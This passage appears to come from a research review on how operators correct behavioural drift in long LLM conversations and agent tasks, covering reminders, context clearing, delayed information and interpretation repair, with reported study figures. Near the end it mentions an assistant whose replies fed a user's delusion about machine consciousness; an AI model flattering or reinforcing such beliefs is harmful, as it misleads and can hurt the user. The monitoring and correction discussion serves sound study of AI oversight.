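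These clusters describe a text's topic and style, not whether it is harmful, but the results suggest why a single correction may fail in a long conversation. Kaplanski points out that if a short memory makes it harder to redirect a loop lastingly, it also makes it harder to correct a loop that has already drifted. Repeating the same inserted passage had less lasting effect than combining different ones. With a full history and at least 1,500 tokens, 54 to 58% of runs stayed out of their original cluster after repeated text, compared with 74 to 79% after varied text. Operators might therefore do better to vary their reminders, although Kaplanski didn't test corrections.

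### When the model has already acted

Restoring a model's behavior doesn't undo what the model has already done. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how much this matters for agents on multi-step tasks. They removed a necessary piece of information from the instructions and supplied it after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the expected number of actions. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

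On short tasks that used software tools, agents that learned the missing goal 10% of the way through solved 78%, almost as many as with complete instructions. Those that learned it at 30% solved 50%, and by 70% the information no longer helped. On code-repair tasks, agents that learned the goal at 90% still solved 71%, compared with 46% for agents that never learned it. Gulati and colleagues found no sharp cutoff overall, although they tested only five points, too few to rule one out. The harm from delay here depends on how many actions relied on a wrong assumption, so it could be large even if the model's beliefs were easy to correct.

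The cutoff can be sharper in reasoning tasks. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) took failed solutions to competition math problems by Qwen3-4B, cut each one at ten points and let the model continue 16 times from each cut. In the examples shown, the model often recovered from the early cuts, but its success rate then dropped sharply and stayed low. The experiment used only failed solutions, most of which probably contained a decisive wrong step. The model also received no correction, so the experiment doesn't show how much help it would have needed to recover.

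### What each method needs to detect

A triggered correction starts only after a person or monitor detects the shift, while an activation cap or a scheduled reminder doesn't depend on detection. An operator can clear the context either on a schedule or after detecting a shift, and clearing it restores the model's behavior equally well at any time. However, this deletes useful information along with the harmful text, and an agent that keeps notes in files may carry the shift into its new context.

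*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) recommends having the model collect everything the user has said and taking the result to a new conversation. *TurnFlow* (2026) provides some support for this, finding that many tasks that models consistently failed over several turns became solvable when one fresh prompt contained all the user's facts and requirements. Adding summaries to the existing conversation or asking the model to correct itself helped much less, with best gains of 3.6 to 7.3% across models. But the three combinations that Shnaidman's summaries failed to restore suggest that a summary can also preserve the problem.

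Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, tried to remove only the part that caused the failure. Their system records how the assistant interpreted each exchange. When the user rejects a proposal, the system estimates the probability that each interpretation had ruled out what the user wanted. It deletes interpretations for which that probability is high, asks the user about those for which it is moderate, and keeps the rest. In conversations on four subjects, the system needed 46 to 79% fewer additional turns to reach the right answer than the best alternative.

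Such a repair requires locating the error as well as noticing it. In controlled tests with the most errors, the first error the system suspected was real 74% of the time. The repair also depends on the user objecting. In the conversation about machine consciousness, the user welcomed the replies that fed the delusion, so a system that waited for an objection would never have started the repair.
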